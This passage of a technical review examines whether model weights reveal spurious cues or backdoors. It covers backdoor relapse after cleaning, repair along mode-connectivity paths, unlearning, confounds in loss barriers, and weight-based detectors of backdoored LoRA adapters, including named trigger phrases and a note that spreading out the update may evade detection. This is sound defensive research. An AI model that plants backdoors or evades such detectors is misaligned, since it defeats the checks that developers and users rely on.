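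PAM greatly reduced the relapse. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the trigger worked on about 5% of images after further training, averaged over four types of backdoor. Larger temporary steps worked better against one backdoor, whose trigger still worked after further training on 33% of images with a step of 0.1, 10% with 0.3, and 0.3% with 0.9. However, accuracy on clean images right after cleaning fell from 94% with the smallest step to 92% with the largest. When Min and colleagues combined the reconstructed triggers with a general method for finding flat regions of the loss, the backdoor returned almost completely. Since both methods used reconstructed triggers, the direction of the step also seems to matter.

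Work on unlearning, which aims to make a model forget particular training data, supports the idea that distance alone is not enough. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that to resist relearning, a model must change mainly the weights that matter for the material to be forgotten and leave alone those that matter for the rest. A model can move far from the original without doing this.

### Repair along a curved path

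In an earlier study, *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) used paths to repair compromised models. They assumed that a user has two compromised models and a small set of clean images. They fitted a curve between the models that kept the loss on the clean images low, then used a model from a point on the curve. A user with only one compromised model can fine-tune it on the clean images and connect the two versions.

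The models at both ends of the curve almost always followed the trigger, but most models between them hardly responded to it. Models only a tenth of the way along were already accurate on clean images and resistant to the trigger. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the repair used 250 clean images. The repaired model and an ordinary fine-tuned one both had 89% accuracy on clean images, but the trigger worked on 4.3% of images for the repaired model and 63% for the fine-tuned one. On CIFAR-10, both methods largely disabled the trigger, but the repaired model was more accurate, at 88% against 84% with 2,500 clean images and 63% against 46% with only 50.

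Models on a path between two models that use the trigger may not use it themselves, even if the loss on clean images stays low along the path. This agrees with Min and colleagues' finding that the loss on clean images reveals little about a trigger. It does not contradict a claim about straight lines, because the path here is curved.

Zhao and colleagues also found that whether a barrier appears depends on the choice of data. They connected an ordinary model to one that they had trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes calculated to cause mistakes. A curve fitted on normal images had no barrier in the loss on normal images, but it had a clear barrier on adversarial examples, which test for robustness, where the two models differ greatly.

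Min and colleagues did not test Zhao and colleagues' method, so it is unknown whether its repairs would survive further training. One reason for caution is that *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025), which also searches for repaired models along curves, found that one round of its procedure was not enough to remove the backdoor, while three rounds were.

### Models that have unlearned the same data

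Cheng and Amiri (2026) asked similar questions about unlearning in language models and classifiers in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*. In unlearning, the developer wants to remove the influence of certain training examples, the forget set, and keep what the model learned from the rest, the retain set. The evidence is indirect because forgetting examples differs from dropping a cue, but in both cases the developer has to tell from the weights whether the removal worked.

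They adapted the definition of connectivity to the two goals. Two unlearned models are connected if, all along a path between them, the retain-set loss never rises above the weighted average of its values at the two ends, and the forget-set loss never falls below the weighted average of its own end values. A forget-set loss below that average would mean that models in the middle of the path remember the data.

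They measured barriers on forget-set scores in two ways. The maximum barrier is the most the score rises above the worse of the two ends, and the mean barrier is the average rise along the path. Measuring from the worse end gives smaller numbers than barrier height does. If the ends score 10 and 30 and the score peaks at 35 at the midpoint, the maximum barrier is 5, while the rise above the average of the ends is 15.

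Paths between unlearned models were often smooth, but this did not mean that unlearning had succeeded, because two models that both failed to forget can be connected just as two successful ones can. On TOFU, a standard test of unlearning, the maximum barrier was 18.1 for a model with about 1 billion parameters that had to forget 1% of the data, and 0.0 for one with about 8 billion parameters that had to forget 10%. Cheng and Amiri note that the smoother paths came with worse unlearning.

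Barriers also appeared between models trained with the same unlearning loss. When the models were trained the same way but with different random seeds, the maximum barrier averaged between 1.2 and 3.0. It rose to 8.8 when only one of them was trained on its examples in a planned order, and to 8.1 when they were trained with different types of optimizer. The developer's choice of training procedure was therefore enough to create a barrier.

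Models within one connected region also behaved very differently. On a task that required forgetting news articles, Cheng and Amiri followed a path along which the scores for forgetting and for retained knowledge barely changed, but a measure of how much the model leaks about its training data, for which 0 is ideal, ranged from −100 to +100. On a classification task about drug interactions, accuracy on the forget set was stable along the path, while accuracy on the retain set and on test data varied considerably. In the first case, the smooth path did not mean that the models along it were equally safe.

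They also followed the straight line from the original model to an unlearned one. The model behaved much like the original for a large part of the line and then changed quickly. It first stopped reproducing the text word for word and only later lost the underlying knowledge. Like Min and colleagues' results, this suggests that knowing where on the line the behaviour changes is more useful than knowing whether there is a barrier.

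The standard for successful unlearning is a model retrained without the forget set, so Cheng and Amiri also measured scores along straight lines between retrained and unlearned models. For most methods, the forget-set scores were not smooth along the line, even when the two models were about equally useful on other tasks. Only negative preference optimization, which trains the model to make unwanted answers less likely, gave smooth scores on TOFU. They conclude that this method works in a similar way to retraining and that the others do not.

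The negative half of this conclusion relies on Conjecture 1, but the comparison lacks a baseline pair of models retrained with different seeds, which might also have a barrier between them. The positive half relies on the converse of Conjecture 1, that connected models share mechanisms. Cheng and Amiri attribute this claim to Lubana and colleagues, who do not make it in general.

The problem is clearest with gradient ascent, a crude method that raises the loss on the forget set and does nothing to protect other knowledge. It connected smoothly to every other method on one task's forget-set scores, and Cheng and Amiri infer from this that all the methods handle the forgotten data similarly. But if neither model can answer questions about the forgotten data, a mixture of the two will usually fail too, regardless of how each model came to forget.

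## What else creates or hides a barrier

A barrier is useful for measuring which cues a model relies on only if little else affects it. Using barriers this way produces a false alarm when a barrier separates two models that follow the same heuristic, and a miss when no barrier separates two models that follow different ones.

Of the experiments below, only those by Juneja and colleagues measured reliance on a cue, by scoring models on HANS. The others measured loss, accuracy, curvature or agreement between models, so they can show that a training choice raises or lowers barriers, but not whether the models' heuristics also changed.

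### Distance and curvature

Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, derived an approximate formula for the barrier between two trained networks. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between their weights, and let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be their Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives that describe how sharply the loss curves upwards around each network. Both networks are at a minimum, so the slope of the loss is zero there. Approximating the loss around each network by a quadratic and combining the two approximations gives the rise at the point where the second network contributes a share $\alpha$ of the weights:

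$$B(\alpha)\approx\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}\big(\alpha H_1+(1-\alpha)H_2\big)\Delta$$

If the curvature is similar at both ends, the rise is greatest halfway along the line, where it equals $hd^2/8$. The distance between the networks is $d$, and the curvature in the direction of the line is $h$. A distance of 2 and a curvature of 0.5 give a barrier of 0.25, and doubling the distance quadruples the barrier.

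The formula is strictly valid only for networks that lie close together. Singh and colleagues tested it on ResNet-20 image classifiers that trained together on CIFAR-10 up to some epoch and then separately. Its predictions were roughly right even though the finished networks were far apart. Networks that split earlier ended up with a wider angle between them. When they split after one or two epochs, a ridge of high error appeared between them within 10 to 20 epochs of separate training and remained until training ended.

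The formula helps explain why Euclidean distance predicted the HANS-LO scores of the BERT models nearly as well as the convexity gap did. It also suggests that false alarms can come from anything that pushes two training runs apart or into more sharply curved regions, since either can raise the barrier between them. But distance alone does not determine whether there is a barrier. Hepburn and colleagues found fully connected networks that were linearly connected even though their weight vectors were nearly at right angles, while some deep ResNets had barriers between them despite having much more similar weight vectors.

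### Training the output layer first

A BERT classifier starts as a pretrained network plus an output layer with random weights. The standard recipe trains both at once, so the random output layer influences how the pretrained weights first change. Linear probing then full fine-tuning instead trains the output layer alone first, then the whole network.

Juneja and colleagues tried training only the output layer on MNLI before fine-tuning the full model. This greatly reduced the convexity gaps between models, and the two clusters almost disappeared, leaving a slight outlier. They had expected this because training only the output layer is a convex problem, so every run should reach about the same output layer and begin full fine-tuning from about the same point.

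The distribution of HANS-LO scores shifted only slightly. If the scores still varied about as much as before, most of the differences in reliance on word overlap now lie within a single basin, where the test would not detect them. Juneja and colleagues suggest that avoiding certain basins may be part of the recipe's advantage, but the small shift in scores only weakly supports this. In Lubana and colleagues' experiments with planted boxes, a ResNet-18 that went through the same two stages on clean images still relied heavily on the box.

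The random output layer cannot be the only source of separate basins. The 48 acceptability models differed only in the order of their training examples, and one of them still ended up in a different basin from the rest.

### More pretraining

Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, which was pretrained for longer and on more text than BERT, on MNLI. It did significantly better than BERT on HANS-LO. The barriers between the RoBERTa models were about as high as those between BERT models, even though the RoBERTa models formed no clear clusters.

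This is a serious problem when comparing a suspect model with a single reference. The barrier between two RoBERTa classifiers can be as large as one between BERT classifiers, yet be a poor indicator of how much either RoBERTa model relies on word overlap. Sorting a population of models is safer, because if no clusters appear, an investigator at least knows not to interpret the barriers.

In *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, Robert Kirk used the RoBERTa result to argue that fine-tuned large language models should differ from one random seed to another. He calls a training process path-dependent if details that should not matter, such as the random seed, affect the outcome.

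Kirk starts from the claim that linearly connected models use similar mechanisms. Fine-tuned BERT models are often disconnected. The language models RoBERTa and T5 were pretrained for much longer, and other researchers have successfully averaged fine-tuned versions of them, which usually requires connectivity. Kirk infers that fine-tuning is path-dependent when pretraining stops well before the model converges. Large language models typically see their pretraining text only once, so they are also far from convergence. Different fine-tuning runs of the same large model should therefore end with different mechanisms and behave differently on shifted data.

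Kirk also proposes a reason. A pretrained model contains many features that could serve the new task about equally well, and different runs may use different ones. Longer pretraining makes one set stand out as the most predictive, so every run uses it. As further evidence, Kirk cites an experiment in which later pretraining checkpoints of RoBERTa were more likely to produce connected models, but notes that it used only one pair of models per setting.

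There are three problems with the argument:

- Kirk takes Juneja and colleagues to have shown that RoBERTa runs are linearly connected. They reported barriers of similar size to BERT's, and only the clusters were missing. The successful averaging in other studies still supports the premise.
- The claim that connected models share mechanisms is the converse of Conjecture 1. The linear model with two equally good features is a counterexample.
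- RoBERTa had both more passes through its text and more training in total than BERT. Large language models make few passes but see far more text than either. If the total amount of training matters more than convergence, they should resemble RoBERTa, and the prediction is reversed.

Kirk wrote the post in about two hours and labels it speculative, but says that experiments could test it. The detector can sort a population of models only if they use different heuristics. If all fine-tuning runs of a large model relied on the same shortcut, there would be no split to find.

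In a Stanford student project, *Effects of Pre-training and Fine-tuning Time on the Linear Connectivity of Language Models*, Thaman fine-tuned BERT and two sizes of RoBERTa on a tenth of QQP and a tenth of MNLI, with two random seeds per model. Thaman reports that the gap between the two seeds shrinks with further fine-tuning and is smaller for models with more pretraining, though still far from zero.

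This is weak evidence, because with one pair per model, the differences between models could be due to chance. The tables give only the change in each gap during fine-tuning, and a gap that shrank more may still have ended larger. Fine-tuning lasted 160,000 steps of 32 examples, about 150 passes through the small sample, compared with three in BERT's standard recipe. The numbers also seem inconsistent. Thaman defines an "improved" convexity gap as the largest convexity gap on any sub-segment of the line. The ordinary convexity gap already covers every sub-segment, so the two should be equal, but for BERT on MNLI Thaman reports changes of 0.49 for the ordinary gap and 0.39 for the improved one. Thaman did not test the models on shifted data.

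### Noise in training

SGD estimates the slope of the loss from a small batch of examples at each step, so its path is noisy. Hepburn and colleagues use an existing formula for the scale of this noise:

$$g=\varepsilon\left(\frac NB-1\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate, $N$ the number of training examples and $B$ the batch size. For half of CIFAR-10's training set (25,000 images) and a learning rate of 0.001, the noise scale is 0.78 with batches of 32 and 0.023 with batches of 1,024.

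A difference between two training sets may act as another source of noise. That would explain why larger batches and lower learning rates removed the barriers between copies trained on different halves of the data. Deeper ResNets were less stable under the same settings.

Seemingly harmless choices, such as how pixel values are scaled, also affected whether a barrier appeared. Hepburn and colleagues trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers on halves of CIFAR-10, using batches of 1,024. They found no barrier between the two copies when they centred the pixel values, but scaling the values to lie between 0 and 1 produced a barrier and a large drop in accuracy. Networks with batch normalization, which standardizes the signals inside a network during training, reached the same basin even with the scaled values. In another experiment, one half of the data contained 20% of the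 images from some classes and the other half 80%. This imbalance produced barriers between ResNets but not between fully connected networks.

None of these experiments measured which features the networks used. Some of the changes could have altered what the networks learned, and Hepburn and colleagues suspect that scaling the pixels loses information. But an auditor who found a barrier between a suspect model and a reference model would still have to rule out differences in batch size, learning rate, preprocessing and class balance before attributing the barrier to a spurious cue.

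With large batches or a low learning rate, two runs from the same starting weights stay in one basin even when their training data differ, so there may be no barrier between models that have learned different cues. The 248 BERT models all used batches of 32 and a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, so comparing them cannot show whether the clusters would persist if either setting changed.

### Incomplete alignment

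Permutation alignment often leaves a large barrier even between networks trained on the same data with the same recipe, as *BUMP* reports for ResNet-20s of ordinary and double width. The planted-cue experiments on ResNet-18 did not include this kind of baseline. ResNet-18 has about four times as many channels per layer as ResNet-20, so its baseline barrier may be lower, but one cannot assume it is zero.

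Transformers, the architecture of BERT and of today's large language models, have further symmetries that reordering units does not address. An attention head computes scores for how much each word should draw on every other word by multiplying the input by a query matrix and a key matrix and comparing the results. The scores depend only on the product of the two matrices, so they stay the same if the query matrix is multiplied by any invertible matrix and the key matrix is adjusted to cancel the effect.

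In the simplest case, an attention head's query and key weights are single numbers. If both are 1 in one network and both are $-1$ in another, their product is 1 in both networks, and the heads behave identically. Halfway between the two networks, both weights are 0, so every score is 0 and the head gives every word equal attention, which creates a barrier unrelated to any cue.

The same freedom exists between the value and output matrices, which determine what information a head passes on. The heads can also change order. Tran and colleagues show that the freedom between the query and key matrices depends on how a model represents word order. Encodings added to the input leave it intact. Rotary encoding, which many recent language models use, puts a rotation between the two matrices, so only transformations that commute with every such rotation cancel out. For a head of dimension 64, this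 reduces the freedom from 4,096 independent numbers to 64.

One alignment method first matches the attention heads, then searches for the best transformation within each matched pair. Researchers tested it by replacing the first attention layer of a trained transformer with a random one and training only that layer, several times over. Matching the heads alone left about 62% to 91% of the original loss barrier, while the full method left about 7% to 12%.

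When they replaced the whole model, the researchers found linear connectivity only on small datasets, and not on ImageNet or three large text collections, despite trying many head orders and random seeds. They acknowledge that this does not rule out a connection. No one has a complete description of the symmetries across all layers of a deep model, and one generally cannot prove that an alignment is the best possible. A barrier between two separately pretrained language models could therefore always be due to a failure of alignment.

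Mixture-of-experts models add another source of mismatch. In a mixture-of-experts layer, several small networks (the experts) process the input, and a gate decides how much each contributes. The layer's output stays the same if the experts are reordered together with their gate weights, or if the same amount is added to every gate score. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* that, under mild conditions, these are the only symmetries of the gate when it uses all the experts. The order of the experts affects barriers, but the shift in gate scores does not, because it cancels at every point on the line between two models.

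Their method first matches the experts, using either the gate weights or the experts' own weights, and then reorders the units within each matched pair. Four experts have 24 possible orders, and the method's choice was usually among the best five. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the loss barrier to between 4% and 11% of its original height. A poor order of experts could leave the barrier almost as high as it was without alignment.

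As in the attention study, most of the network was frozen and identical in every run, which made alignment easier. Both studies measured only loss and accuracy. They show that alignment can greatly reduce barriers unrelated to heuristics, but they did not test whether a barrier between models with different heuristics would remain after alignment.

These symmetries matter most for models that started from different weights, because fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model begin with the same heads and experts in the same order. Juneja and colleagues checked their BERT models for alignment, but only for reorderings of units within each head, so a small mismatch of the more general kind could remain.

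### Improvements near the ends of the line

The loss along a line does not always rise steadily towards the middle. *BUMP* reports a peak in test accuracy near each end of the line between two aligned ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10. In networks 16 times the usual width, mixing in 10% of the other network's weights raised accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points. Without alignment, the same mixture lowered it by 0.07 points.

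The researchers ruled out several simple explanations:

- Moving towards a random point at the same distance produced no gain, so a small disturbance of the weights is not enough.
- Moving towards a version of the other network in which they had randomly reversed the direction of about half the weight differences produced no gain either.
- Adding random noise to the first network's outputs, in amounts fitted to the real change, did not improve accuracy.

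On the test images that the mixed network corrected, its answer matched the other network's top answer for about 41 images per pair. It matched an unrelated third network's top answer for about 39, which suggests that the mixed network was not simply copying the other network. The remaining hypothesis, which the researchers leave for future work, is that the second network provides an "informed" form of regularization that sharpens the first network's decisions.

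Mixing the weights of two aligned networks can lower the test loss below that of the originals, which affects the choice of measurement. For the 16-times-wide networks, the test loss was about 0.222 at the best mixture, compared with 0.235 for the original networks. If the loss rises again in the middle, the convexity gap is above zero even when the barrier height is not. Aligned networks trained in the same way can therefore have a small convexity gap without any known difference in heuristic. Hepburn and colleagues saw similar dips in some of their networks, so they measured the barrier from the bottom of the dips. An auditor who uses the convexity gap needs a threshold based on pairs of models known to behave alike.

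### Connected models that behave differently

A flat loss can hide a large change in behaviour. Hepburn and colleagues trained fully connected networks on different halves of CIFAR-10 and found no barrier in test loss along the line between them, although accuracy along that line fell by about 16%. They attribute this to overfitting.

Their satellite-image experiment is closer to a test of different cues. They trained copies of a VGG classifier on pictures of the same places taken at different wavelengths of light, so each copy had to learn from what its own wavelength showed. They used a low learning rate and batches of 256. The loss barriers between the copies were small or close to zero, but the precision of the networks on the line between them fell by up to 15%, with larger drops when the wavelengths were further apart. The test images came from both wavelengths, so each copy may have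 done badly on the other's images. That would raise the average loss of the two endpoints and make a barrier harder to see. An auditor should measure both accuracy and loss on data that both models handle well.

A low-loss region can also be large enough to hold many different functions. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, studied the convex hulls of groups of trained networks. A convex hull contains every weighted average of the networks in a group, so it extends the straight line between two networks to larger groups. If the networks shared enough early training, the loss stayed low throughout the hull, and points inside it performed better than the trained networks themselves. The hulls had as many dimensions as the number of networks allowed. Even with 300 small image classifiers, there was no sign that further networks would stop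 adding new directions.

Yunis also compared the training examples that different networks got right. If all the networks in a hull made the same mistakes, the share of examples they all got right would equal their accuracy. For networks with training accuracy below 100%, that share was substantially lower, and Yunis concludes that the networks are not similar functions. The size of the difference is hard to interpret, because the share falls with the number of networks compared, even if their mistakes are random. With 90% accuracy and independent mistakes, two networks would both be right on 81% of examples, but ten would all be right on only 35%.

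Networks from different hulls had even less in common, so belonging to the same hull was somewhat informative. Hepburn and colleagues found a similar pattern in ResNets on CIFAR-10, where two networks from one basin gave the same wrong answer on about 20% of test images, compared with 10.5% for networks with different starting weights. But the networks from one basin included weighted averages of the same two models, which makes some of the agreement automatic.

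Neither study identified a cue that caused the shared or differing mistakes. Two networks can disagree on many images because of random differences in training and still rely equally on the background. A later chapter of Yunis's thesis measures reliance on spurious cues, but it does so to test training methods that make networks learn more features.

### Regions that training does not leave

Two models can also lie in separate regions with no loss barrier between them. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* explains how noise can keep training inside a region even if a path of low loss leads out of it. The effect is like that of random shocks on a ball in a valley with a level floor and walls that are steeper in the middle than at either end. As the shocks keep pushing the ball up the walls, it tends to drift away from the steep part.

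The paper's simplest model has the loss

$$V(x,y)=\tfrac12\,g(y)\,x^2$$

where $y$ is the position along the valley, $x$ the distance from its centre line and $g(y)$ the steepness of the walls. The loss is zero everywhere on the centre line. Noise of strength $T$ keeps $x$ moving, so that the average of $x^2$ is $T/g(y)$. The slope of the loss along the valley is $\tfrac12 g'(y)x^2$, so the average force along it is $-\tfrac T2\,g'(y)/g(y)$, which points towards the less steep part. In the long run, the time spent at each position is proportional to $1/\sqrt{g(y)}$. If the walls are four times as steep in the middle as at the ends, the ball spends half as much time there. (The paper's version omits the factor of one half, which makes the effect look stronger but does not change its direction.)

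To see whether real networks behave this way, the researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and built curved paths of low loss between them. Curvature rose along these paths away from the trained networks. The researchers then placed networks partway along a path and continued training, returning the weights to the path every 15 steps. The networks drifted back to the nearest end, even where this raised the loss slightly. They drifted faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as one would expect if noise is responsible.

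The same pattern appeared on straight lines between networks that had shared their early training. Curvature still rose along these lines when the networks had separated so late that the loss barrier between them had largely disappeared. Two networks can therefore pass the usual test for being in the same basin even though ordinary training would almost never lead from one to the other.

If such regions correspond to different heuristics, a test based on loss would miss the difference. The researchers suggest that these forces may separate networks that generalize well from networks that overfit, but they measured only loss and curvature. They cite the BERT basins as supporting evidence, but loss barriers separate those basins. A more direct test would use the BERT models whose output layers Juneja and colleagues trained first. The loss barriers between those models nearly vanished while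 their HANS-LO scores changed little, so one could check whether curvature still separates the word matchers from the rest.

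## Other detectors that need no shifted test data

A connectivity test cannot find a spurious cue that only a network's output layer has learned to use, because no barrier can arise between two classifiers that share all their hidden layers. An investigator can instead inspect the output layer directly. It has one weight per class for each feature from the hidden layers, and a large weight on a background feature would be a clear sign that the classifier uses the background. But the features are unlabeled, so the investigator cannot tell from a large weight alone whether a feature represents the background.

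### Matching class weights with words

One way around this is to use features that already correspond to words. CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on images and their captions, turns both images and texts into vectors. A photograph of a fire truck and the words "fire truck" get similar vectors. A simple classifier on top of CLIP has one weight vector per class in the same space, so an investigator can compare each class's weights with the vector for any phrase.

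Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, built a detector called BEE on this idea. (An earlier version had the name *WASP*.) For image classifiers, it works as follows:

1. Take the vector of each class name as the starting weights for that class.
2. Train these weights on the dataset, keeping CLIP itself fixed.
3. Run a captioning model on the training images and extract the main phrases from the captions.
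4. Use a language model and WordNet, a database of word meanings, to remove phrases that refer to any of the classes.
5. Score each remaining phrase against each class, and keep the highest scores.

The score of phrase $c$ for class $k$ is

$$s_{k}(c)=w_k\cdot M(c)-\min_{k'}\,w_{k'}\cdot M(c)$$

where $w_k$ is the trained weight vector of the class and $M(c)$ the vector of the phrase. Suppose "firemen" has a similarity of 0.30 with the weights for "fire truck" and 0.05 with those of the class it matches least. Its score is 0.25. A vaguer phrase such as "outdoors" might have similarities of 0.20 and 0.15, which give a score of 0.05. To decide how many phrases to keep, BEE sorts the scores, draws a straight line from the highest to the lowest, and cuts the list where the smoothed scores fall furthest below the line.

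Small differences in similarity matter because the classifier multiplies similarities by 100 before turning them into probabilities. If an image's similarity to one class is 0.05 higher than its similarity to another, the classifier gives the first class about 150 times the probability of the second ($e^5\approx148$).

The score subtracts only the lowest similarity, so a phrase can score highly for hundreds of classes at once if a single class does not match it. The score also uses only the final weights, so a phrase that CLIP already placed near the class name would score highly even if training had changed nothing. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally separate what the classifier learned from the dataset and what it inherited from CLIP.

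### Firemen and peafowl

The most striking cues came from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Păduraru and colleagues chose three cues that BEE had found, made 1,000 pictures for each prompt with an image generator, and checked the pictures by hand. Some pictures showed an animal alone and others showed it with the cue. The table gives the classifier's answers in percent.

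| Animal | Added cue | Correct without the cue | Correct with the cue | Wrong answer that BEE predicted | Share of that answer with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100.0 | 5.3 | Fire truck | 93.4 |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5 | 0.9 | Crossword | 36.6 |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8 | 10.6 | American lobster | 37.2 |

No picture of an animal alone received the wrong answer that BEE predicted. The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence of a shortcut, since a plate of food in the foreground could also distract a classifier that had learned none. The peafowl result is much clearer than those of the two dog experiments, where more than half the pictures with the cue were classified as neither the dog nor the class that BEE predicted.

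The size of the effect may also depend on the image generator. Accuracy fell only to 50% on 20 ChatGPT-4o pictures of a peafowl and a firefighter, although the model labelled every picture it got wrong "fire truck". The researchers report similar results for real news photographs found by search. The cue is therefore real, but the first generator's pictures probably exaggerate its effect.

Firemen in the image also misled other ImageNet classifiers, to very different degrees. All ten that the researchers highlight recognized every peafowl when it was alone. With firemen present, their accuracy ranged from 4.6% for AlexNet, an early image classifier, to 81.5% for the transformer Swin-B. These networks don't involve CLIP, so the association must come at least partly from ImageNet.

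The same result is a serious limitation for an auditor. BEE examines a classifier that the auditor trains on top of CLIP, which takes about two minutes once the captions are ready. Unless the audited model is also built this way, its features can't be matched to words, and BEE can only show which cues a model could learn from the dataset. An auditor who wanted to know whether the model behaved more like AlexNet or Swin-B would still have to test it on pictures of peafowl and firemen, though BEE would show which pictures to make.

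### When the training data contain no exceptions

BEE does not need training examples in which the cue is wrong. To test this, Păduraru and colleagues used Waterbirds, a dataset in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. They removed all the exceptions from the training data and used BEE to identify the cues. Then they trained a new classifier with a penalty that kept each cue equally close to the weights of every class.

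On the worst combination of bird and background, this classifier was right 57.9% of the time, compared with 43.2% after ordinary training. Penalising randomly chosen phrases unrelated to the classes gave 46.6%, so most of the gain came from BEE's choice of phrases. On the worst group in a collection of online comments, accuracy was 31.3% with BEE's phrases, 18.6% after ordinary training and 19.1% with random phrases. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender, the penalty made almost no difference.

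BEE also found a cue in hospital notes on chest X-rays. Notes that report no disease often mention the "chest examination", while the others describe the disease directly. Adding that phrase to every note lowered the classifier's recall for diseased cases by 2.2%. This effect is much smaller than the one on peafowl, so a high score does not indicate how much harm a cue does.

BEE's phrases come from captions, which limits what it can find in images. A caption is unlikely to mention the 3×3-pixel box that Lubana and colleagues added to their images, or a faint texture left by one make of camera.

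### Comparing the weights for two tasks

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) addresses reliance on cues from cameras and scanners. Its method works on networks whose features have no names, but the investigator must name the cue in advance. In the main experiment, a network classifies fetal ultrasound images as showing the head, abdomen, femur or thorax. The images came from several models of scanner, so the network might recognize the scanner instead of the anatomy.

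The researchers freeze the trained network, attach a new output layer and train only that layer to recognize the scanner. Each scanner and each body part then has a weight vector over the same features. The researchers remove directions in which the features barely vary, keeping at least 50 directions and enough to cover 99% of the variance. They measure the cosine similarity between the scanner vectors and the body-part vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

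This can separate information a network merely contains from information it uses. The new layer recognized the scanner 77% of the time from features the network had learned only for anatomy. But the scanner vectors were nearly perpendicular to the body-part vectors, which suggests that the network hardly used the scanner to identify the body part.

To decide what counts as a high similarity, the researchers estimated a null distribution, the range of values to expect when two tasks are unrelated. They trained separate networks to predict body part, scanner, hospital and other labels, then compared weight vectors across tasks. The similarities clustered tightly around zero.

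This baseline is doubtful because the 317th feature of one network need not represent the same thing as the 317th feature of another, which is also why models need permutation alignment. Two separately trained output layers could therefore be nearly perpendicular even if both networks relied on the same property of the image, so the null distribution may be too narrow.

The induced-bias experiment has a better baseline. The researchers made one dataset with 300 images of each body part from each of three scanners, and another in which about 70% of the images of each body part came from a single scanner. The similarities stayed within the null distribution with the balanced data but rose with the biased data. The rise was larger when one network learned the body part, the scanner and the other labels together.

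The researchers infer from the rise in similarity that the network had adopted the shortcut, but the rise could have another explanation. Suppose a network has two features, shape and texture, and recognizes body parts by shape alone, so that its weights are $(1,0)$. A scanner layer trained on balanced data would use only texture and learn $(0,1)$, for a similarity of 0. In the biased data, shape also helps to predict the scanner, so the scanner layer might learn $(0.6,0.8)$. The similarity is now 0.6, although the body-part classifier has not changed. The researchers acknowledge that the method does not show the direction of the shortcut. An auditor could partly solve this by training the scanner layer on balanced data.

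If the bias were complete, with every body part having its own scanner, the method could not work on the training data. The two sets of labels would be the same, so the new layer would learn the same thing as the old one whatever the network relied on. The method therefore needs some images with unusual combinations, such as a femur from a scanner mostly used for another body part. Anyone who has enough of those can check whether the classifier gets them right.

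The researchers also examined an existing model that predicts premature birth. Its weights were moderately similar to those of a layer trained to predict the length of the cervix, an accepted sign of risk, and only weakly similar to those of a layer trained to predict the scanner. They were strongly similar to those of a layer trained to predict birth weight, but that layer could barely do so. The researchers disregarded this result because a similarity means little unless the layer used for comparison is good at its own task.

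### Training a detector on weights

One can train a classifier on many models to distinguish those that rely on a hidden cue from those that don't, instead of interpreting a model's weights. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes growing research that treats trained networks as data in this way.

LoRA adapters suit this approach because they are small and plentiful. An adapter changes how a large language model behaves without altering the original weights. For each weight matrix it adapts, it stores two thin matrices whose product is the update $\Delta W$. A full update to a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix would have about 4.2 million numbers, but at rank 16, which is common, the adapter stores 65,536.

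The detectors look for backdoors, which attackers plant on purpose, but similar cues can arise by accident. *LoRA Users Beware* (2025) points out that leftover markup or templated prompts in the training data may correlate with certain labels.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, expected a backdoor to leave a concentrated update, because a rule that links one trigger to one response is simple. They measured this with the update's singular values, which give its strength along each of its independent directions. For each of the four matrices in an attention layer (query, key, value and output), they calculated five statistics:

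- the largest singular value
- the overall size of the update (its Frobenius norm)
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all of them
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate
- the kurtosis of the update's entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme

For example, singular values of 9, 0.5 and 0.5 give a share of 0.9 and an entropy of 0.39. Three equal values give a share of 0.33 and an entropy of 1.10.

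The resulting 20 numbers go into a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds them up with learned weights. For each base model, the training set contained 400 clean adapters (50 for each of eight ordinary datasets) and 100 with backdoors. The test set had 50 new adapters of each kind. The detector classified all of them correctly for all three base models, which had between 2 and 3 billion parameters. Detection does not require running an adapter or knowing the trigger.

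### What the labelled adapters supply

The detector works without knowledge of the trigger in the adapter under test, but its training set contains 100 examples of similar backdoors. In both the training and test sets, the trigger was either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and the attackers had altered 1%, 3% or 5% of the adapter's training data. All the adapters in the main experiment changed only the 21st layer. Perfect accuracy shows that the detector recognizes new copies of these two attacks. Its accuracy has not been established for other kinds of backdoor or, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues acknowledge, for an attacker who deliberately spreads the update out.

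A detector trained this way could itself learn a spurious cue. If the two groups of adapters differ in anything besides the backdoor, such as the mixture of tasks, the logistic regression can use that difference. The most informative statistic also changed with the base model, which is some reason for caution. It was the share of the largest singular value for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma.

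The test set is also small for a method intended to screen public collections of adapters. Finding no false alarms among 50 clean adapters is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. Even a rate of 1% would produce 2,000 false alarms in a collection of 200,000.

A more basic problem is that many of the "clean" adapters probably rely on ordinary spurious cues, because they were trained on ordinary data, which tend to contain shortcuts. The detector learned to treat these adapters as normal. To detect reliance on word overlap instead of a trigger, someone would need hundreds of adapters that rely on it and hundreds that do not, and they could build those only for a cue they already suspected.

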